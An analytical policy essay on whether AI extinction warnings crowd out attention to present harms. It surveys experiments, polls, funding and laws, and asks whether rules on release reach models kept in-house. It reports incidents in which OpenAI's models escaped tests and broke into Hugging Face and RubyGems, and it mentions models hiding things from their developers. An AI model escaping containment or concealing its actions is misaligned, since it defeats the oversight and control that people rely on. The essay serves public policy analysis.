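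Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, or how large its impact would be. The third experiment asked about all three. This table gives the effect of reading about existential risk, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would probably have passed the usual 5 percent test by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

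| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people slightly more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not make people doubt that it could cause immediate harm, and may have strengthened that belief. In the third experiment, participants rated immediate harm as more likely than existential harm, whichever headlines they had read.

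The 0.42-point drop in the second experiment is the kind of effect critics predicted, and it narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). It did not recur in the third experiment, where a rough calculation from the published p-value puts the effect between −0.2 and +0.4 points. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The paper's title is therefore a little too confident, but any distraction among readers was probably small.

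The experiments provide much less evidence about institutions. Participants read a handful of headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards, whereas real coverage lasts for months. They could also rate both dangers as highly as they liked, but newspapers, foundations and committees have to leave things out because their space, money and time are limited. Buolamwini's complaint was about money and legislators' attention, which a survey of the public can't measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

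### Laws, searches and money

At the end of 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked for evidence that talk of extinction was distracting institutions from AI's present harms. He disclosed that he was closer to the people who worry about catastrophe. He also pointed out that although attention is limited, extra attention to extinction could draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI instead of from present harms. He examined five kinds of evidence and thought each one weak by itself.

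Grunewald first looked at policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came after months of publicity about extinction, yet it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. Britain's AI Safety Summit that November suggested that concern about extinction was crowding out present harms, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald gave the summit less weight because an international summit naturally focuses on global dangers.

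Grunewald then used a statistical model to compare Google searches from January 2022 onwards. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. He admitted that the model probably left out factors that influenced both kinds of search. On Twitter, critics such as Whittaker gained followers faster, if anything, while extinction was in the news. Journalists covering the warnings may have drawn readers' attention to these critics by asking them for a response.

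Grunewald's fourth kind of evidence was funding. The Ford and MacArthur foundations continued to make large grants to groups working on present harm, and in November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. His last was a comparison with environmentalism, where people seldom complain that climate change distracts from the loss of habitats. He doubted this comparison because he thought hardly any environmentalists care only about present damage, so few people would have reason to complain.

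Three more years of lawmaking have mostly supported him. California and New York have each passed laws on both chatbots and catastrophic risk, while Congress has acted on sexual deepfakes but not on catastrophic risk. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder, reports that in July 2026 Illinois almost unanimously passed a law on frontier AI, the first in the US to require annual independent audits.

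These laws don't rule out competition between the two causes. A legislature keen to regulate AI will pass both kinds of law, and nobody knows how many more protections against present harm California would have adopted without the long fight over SB 1047. But if either cause has lost out, it looks more likely to be catastrophic risk. Governors vetoed or weakened the strictest frontier bills, and when Trump set out to override state AI laws, he made an exception for those protecting children.

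Funding has also continued. In October 2025 ten philanthropies, including Ford, MacArthur and others from the 2023 group, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to make AI serve people and communities. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, offered about $40 million for technical safety research. Its donors might never have funded work on biased hiring software, so their grants did not necessarily take money from that work. Competition seems more plausible for researchers' time and public research budgets, which Grunewald's figures did not cover.

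### Which warnings move people

Talk of extinction could be a poor way to win support even if it does not push other concerns aside. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested eighteen messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. The study aimed to find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative.

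Jobs ranked first on average, children second, and existential risk last. The messages about children scored most consistently, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. On mental health, a single unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can make a whole subject look weak, and that could be true of existential risk too.

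The method produces a ranking, so the message in last place may still persuade many people. Weapons of mass destruction, also a catastrophic risk, ranked third, ahead of inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the last-place message ranked low because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger outside their experience. The test did not examine these explanations, but the last one fits the results best, because weapons also kill people and still ranked third.

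People may not act on a harm even when they find it compelling. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the danger from AI as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That may help explain why job losses have so far led to little more than disclosure rules.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a British trial from March 2026 in which a different harm ranked first. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The American test had no environmental theme and the British one had none specifically about children, so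 the rankings are hard to compare, but extinction came last in both.

Neither group of researchers was neutral. Two of the American study's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and the other two work for a campaign agency and a think tank. But they take extinction seriously and say that such warnings moved them, so their result went against their own experience. Social Change Lab advises campaigners. Its application for $52,750 to run tests of this kind, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists recent donors including the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund, but does not link any of them to this trial.

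Arguments about extinction can persuade people who have more time to consider them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20 percent lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend and was already worried, and the survey did not check whether anyone later acted on their concern.

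### Voters and members of parliament

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues from the message tests that campaigners should begin with harm people can see in their own lives and let people learn about larger dangers later. The post contrasts PauseAI's biggest protest against extinction risk, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition of more than 1,800 signatures that ended a data centre project in a small Pennsylvania town.

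That comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march. The 2025 statement against superintelligence gathered far more signatures than the petition, though from all over the world. The petition's success is more impressive than its size. Local officials had the power to stop the data centre, whereas no official in London could have given the marchers what they wanted.

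The post also gives a strong counterexample to its own advice. ControlAI, with three full-time staff, used arguments about extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly support AI safety measures. Much like the Harvard audience, a politician in a meeting can hear the whole argument and ask questions, and a small group can reach a hundred politicians far more easily than millions of voters. Passing a law takes much more than public support for a campaign, though, and Britain's planned AI bill was stalled when the post appeared.

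The post concludes that talk of extinction persuades politicians but is the wrong way to build public pressure. The evidence supports this fairly well. It also fits the history of California's SB 53, which a few legislators and experts got passed without a mass movement. A stricter law, which the industry would fight harder, might also need public pressure.

### From worry to votes

National polls give little sign that Americans' worry about extinction crowds out their worry about present harm. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults. In it, 52 percent said that the growing use of AI in everyday life made them feel more concerned than excited, compared with 37 percent in 2021, and only 9 percent felt the opposite. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next twenty years rose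 from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent, even as warnings of extinction became more prominent.

In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) reports that 74 percent said the same of foreign competition and 60 percent of illegal immigration, while 62 percent worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. The two concerns about AI were almost level in an Associated Press poll that month. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought so of protecting workers.

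Poll answers depend heavily on the question. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic survey in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, which is hard to reconcile with the 62 percent in October. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent are concerned about a possible threat to human survival. Respondents can also say that everything worries them, but when they have to choose, as in the American message test, they put extinction last.

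Worry about AI is also a poor predictor of how people vote. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less, but that respondents cared more about inflation and the economy. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about superintelligence, said that AI was not most Americans' chief concern and should not be. Large majorities can also fail to get the laws they want. In 2013, around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but the Senate blocked a bill to expand them.

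On the other side, *UK Compass*, a study of British opinion, found that people who favour AI regulation are more likely to vote than those who don't. That makes them worth a politician's attention, but it doesn't show that AI decides their vote. American voters who care most about AI may not know which party to choose, since the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports little confidence in either party to manage it.

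The November ballots on data centres turned concern into votes because they dealt with a single local issue. In a congressional election, voters weigh AI alongside prices, immigration and party loyalty, so someone who is frightened of AI can still vote for a candidate who opposes every restriction on it.

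## Would rules won on present harm reduce catastrophic risk?

Anger about present harm can produce restrictions that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Most of the rules described so far apply when a company offers a system to the public or when somebody uses it in a particular way. A company could obey all of these rules while training a dangerous model and using it internally.

Researchers call this internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines as making a model available only within the company that developed it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, give several reasons why a model may be more dangerous inside the company than after release. Staff often use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. The model may be able to read the company's code, run programs on its servers and start training other models.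 There are also no customers or outside researchers to notice when it behaves oddly.

### One model, seven rules

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is better at hacking and AI research than anything on sale, but never sells it because it is worth more as a tool for building the next model. Employees use a helpful-only version every day, and a configuration mistake lets it reach the internet. The model might attack outside systems, be stolen, or help build a successor that nobody can control.

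| Rule | When it usually applies | Effect on the in-house model |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit | When a child uses a product | None |
| Ban on a particular use | When somebody uses AI for that purpose | None, unless the ban covers AI research |
| Licence to release | Before a public launch | None |
| Independent testing | Before a public launch | None, unless testing starts earlier |
| Incident reporting | After something goes wrong | Some, if the company notices and reports it |
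| Liability | After somebody suffers harm | Some, because carelessness becomes expensive |
| Limit on data centres | Before construction | Could slow training, but probably not by much |

Age limits and New York's ban on flattering chatbots are irrelevant here because the model has no young users. A ban on specific uses of AI would help only if it covered the dangerous use, as Representative Casar's proposed ban on AI that builds better AI would.

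A rule that requires a licence to release a model does not apply to models a company never releases. The June 2026 order against Anthropic went a little further because it covered the company's foreign employees, but American staff could have continued using the models. Some older licensing systems cover testing as well as sale. American drug companies need clearance before they test a drug on people, and California requires a permit to test a driverless car on public roads, so officials learn about products that may never go on sale. The equivalent for AI might be a permit to connect a model under test to the internet. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports a similar idea from Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who suggested that regulators could restrict internet access until a company had fixed its safety problems. In this example, restricting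 internet access would do more good than any rule about sales.

Independent testing can find a danger before it hurts anyone, but a test tied to release may come after months of internal use, or never. A single early test would not be enough either. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, yet the company decides whether any one change was big enough to disclose. They also point out that a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a ban on deployment that would not affect a system that never left the company. The bill would let officials demand a developer's code and model, but they would have to know which developer to ask.

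SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the frontier AI laws in California and New York, address internal use of models. The largest developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, and send officials confidential summaries of the risk every quarter. But neither law defines "extensively" or gives officials a way to check the summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report on each in-house model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. That would make the summaries more useful, but officials would still have to rely on the company's own account.

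### Does European law cover it?

The EU's AI Act may reach further than American law. It covers systems that a company puts into service "for its own use", and Kwon and Casper argue that this includes internal deployment. They read the act as exempting systems built solely for scientific research, but not a model that speeds up commercial development. The European Commission told Soares that companies must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until they retire it.

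Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less sure. He described the act as "product legislation", centred on when something goes on the market, and saw no consensus on how regulators' powers apply to unreleased models. The Commission's case looks stronger for a model that already does a company's daily work than for one still in testing, and OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face. Kwon and Casper note that even if the act applies, regulators would mostly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. The code of practice requires a detailed report on a model only when it goes on the market.

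### Reports and lawsuits

Incident reporting can cover in-house models because the European code and both state laws include accidents inside a company. But it depends heavily on companies' honesty. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May 2026, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

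*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine industries with established reporting systems, including aviation, medicines and nuclear power. It cites an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. Most of the reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Far fewer people would witness an incident involving an AI model used only in-house, and all of them may work for the same company.

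Wei and Heim also found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both teaching safety lessons and punishing the people responsible. A company that fears a fine has a reason to keep quiet about a near miss, so Wei and Heim suggest a separate system for each purpose. This matters especially for catastrophic risk, because regulators need to learn from near misses before a disaster happens. Public anger tends to favour punishment, so a law written in response to it could discourage the most useful reports.

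Liability doesn't depend on release. On 29 September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on California's computer crime law and on a newer law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the suit meritless. European law is more forgiving in one respect. Gori told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that its product left its control against the manufacturer's will.

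If the suit succeeds, developers will have a strong reason to contain models they never intend to sell. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a model with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is at most $500 million, or 1 percent of the expected damage. Liability therefore works much better against break-ins than against catastrophes, and no one could sue after human extinction.

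A limit on data centres also applies to companies that don't sell their models, since they still need computing power for training. But a company short of chips would probably cut its public services before its in-house work.

### Can one set of rules serve both aims?

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that lawmakers don't have to choose between addressing present and future risks. Lawmakers can amend an existing law on present harm to deal with new dangers instead of starting from nothing. Testers who try to make a model produce abusive text also learn how easily people can manipulate it and what dangerous information it contains. Fear of catastrophe may also win support for rules on present harm from people who don't usually care about privacy or discrimination.

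American drug law shows how one law can prepare the way for a stricter one, since Congress built the 1962 rules on the 1938 act. But the 1938 act already had officials examining drugs before sale. A law that makes a chatbot remind children to take breaks doesn't give anyone the skill or power to inspect a frontier model. Adam's Law should help more, because its audits will create paid work for people who know how to test AI systems. A rule on present harm is therefore much more likely to prepare the way for stricter ones if it trains and pays people to examine models.

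Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend treating both kinds of risk as a well-run company would. A chemical manufacturer plans for spills this year and for long-term changes that could end its business. It charts each risk by likelihood and impact, then decides whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. In the paper's illustration, bias is very likely but has a lower impact, while extinction is unlikely but has a very high one.

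The chart would clarify disagreements but not settle them, since many people who fear extinction deny that it is unlikely. Sætra and Danaher also suggest that the two groups could ally when there is a political opportunity and get a law passed that covers both sets of risks. They concede that some critics would refuse. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, has said that people focused on extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harm. An alliance on one subject, such as audits, seems more realistic than a common programme.

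### Catastrophe built from smaller harms

Kwon and Casper's gap matters most if a catastrophe comes from one extremely capable model. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that a catastrophe could instead be "accumulative", with many smaller harms weakening society until one further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with a "decisive" catastrophe, a sudden disaster caused by a superintelligence.

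Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated news has made sensible public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, hackers get into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No AI system in the story could have destroyed civilisation by itself.

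On this account, rules about data security, surveillance and disinformation would reduce existential risk directly. Kasirzadeh recommends that regulators in different sectors monitor these harms and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. Decisive risks would still require central control of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear weapons control.

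One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That example also supports the objection, because economies recovered, and worldwide connections helped scientists share data and develop vaccines. The 2040 story shows how an accumulative catastrophe might happen, but it isn't evidence of how likely one is. It is still a good reason to distinguish between present harms, because a breach that exposes a weakness in the power grid matters far more to Kasirzadeh's argument than one that exposes a few embarrassing chat logs.

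### How the rules could backfire

Rules that lawmakers write in response to one incident may not prevent the next. After the Hugging Face breach, an obvious remedy was to keep tests off the internet. That would do little about a model that quietly makes mistakes, or hides something, while helping to design its successor.

They may also run out of time or goodwill. California has passed laws on both kinds of risk, but the danger is greater in Congress, because Trump's plan to override state AI laws exempts child safety laws. Campaigners for children could accept such a deal, which would keep their own laws but override California's rules on catastrophic risk.

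Strict rules could also drive work abroad, as Singapore's pause on data centres drove construction to Malaysia. But a company can avoid rules on release more easily by staying where it is and not releasing the model. If a release means months of testing and the threat of lawsuits, using the best model only in-house becomes more attractive. The public would then not learn about the faults that customers and independent researchers find in released models. This is a serious objection to tightening release rules alone, but lawmakers could largely answer it by requiring the same tests before a company uses a model extensively in-house.

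### Will a smaller disaster wake governments?

Some people accept that present rules are inadequate but expect a warning shot to produce better ones. They point out that companies frequently release and replace models, and that a model can excel at one task and do poorly at another. A dangerous system might therefore attempt something alarming and fail before any system is capable enough to succeed.

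The website If Anyone Builds It argues that people probably wouldn't learn the right lesson from an AI disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say they had to build better AI quickly to defend against the next attack. The site also contrasts AI failures with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA could trace the fire's probable causes because its engineers understood the spacecraft, and most of its later missions succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually can't find the cause with that precision, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

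The site's other two examples concern politics. COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory accident as its origin. The attacks of 11 September 2001 helped lead to an invasion of Iraq, a largely unrelated country, because some American officials already wanted one. In both cases the response depended on more than the size of the shock. An AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government were already prepared to propose one.

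Some campaigners for a pause draw the same conclusion about the public. Suppose an AI system that manages intensive-care equipment kills patients in several hospitals. Early reports might blame a power cut in one city and a faulty software update in another. By the time investigators found the common cause, most people might have settled on an explanation or lost interest. Only those who already understood how such a system could fail would recognise the deaths as a warning.

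The reaction to the summer's break-ins partly supports this view. People did respond to them, but drew quite different conclusions. Soares reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay in September arguing for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed it. All four had warned of catastrophic risk for years. A Commission spokesperson, asked about Amodei's proposal, said Europe already had "everything in place", and Hugging Face's chief executive wanted defenders to have more access to AI.

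People can also become used to danger when nothing terrible follows. Hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters on several flights before 1986. Each shuttle returned safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as acceptable. Then the seals failed on the Challenger, and all seven astronauts died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. A series of AI break-ins that do little damage could likewise lead regulators to accept them, even if each one involves a more capable model.

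Governments could reduce the risk of both panic and complacency by deciding in advance which events would trigger which response. SB 53 partly does this by defining certain kinds of deception by a model as critical incidents, but it requires only a report when one occurs. The proposed Kill Switch Act would let officials order a shutdown.

### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that present harms or catastrophic risks justify drastic restrictions on AI. They expect AI to change jobs slowly, because businesses need time to build products and reorganise work. For catastrophic risks, their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They developed the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary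 Government Intervention*, which the institute published in May 2026.

They consider a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts before harm has occurred, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. In their view, stopping the spread of dangerous AI would require licensing models and restricting access to capable ones, including open models, and could lead to government control over published research. They expect these measures to delay the spread by only a few months, because rivals soon match the best models. Nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, and AI has no comparable bottleneck.

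Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make targets harder to attack and dangerous materials harder to obtain. Software companies learned to live with automated tools that find security flaws far faster than people can, because defenders used the same tools to fix the flaws first. Governments could pay for similar testing at hospitals, schools and power companies. They could also improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA to make a biological attack harder. These measures work regardless of who the attacker is or which model they use.

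Resilience has an advantage over release rules because it can protect against unreleased models. Better security at Hugging Face could have stopped OpenAI's models even though they were never on sale. Resilience also avoids the kind of overreaction that followed some nuclear accidents.

But the in-house model also exposes a weakness in the argument. Defenders kept up with earlier hacking tools because they could use them too, whereas nobody outside a company can use a model that it keeps to itself. Hugging Face had to defend itself with a different model. Resilience is also more convincing against criminals than against a system that its own developer can't control, since a superintelligence might find ways around every defence. Kapoor and Narayanan think such a system is much less likely than their opponents do, and much of the disagreement depends on that judgment. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*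 rejects it and calls their view of AI deeply wrong, but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing AI down would also weaken defences.

A delay of a few months is more useful than Kapoor and Narayanan sometimes imply. Defenders could use the time to repair their systems, and both writers accept that testing models before release could provide it. They also support audits and transparency, so their position is compatible with several of the rules in the table.

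They admit that governments have invested too little in resilience. Resilience needs money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with one order. Present harm may be a better argument for this spending than for limits on development, since a hospital that has lost patient records to hackers needs better security whether or not AI was involved. But hospitals suffered such attacks long before AI agents could carry them out, and many are still poorly defended.
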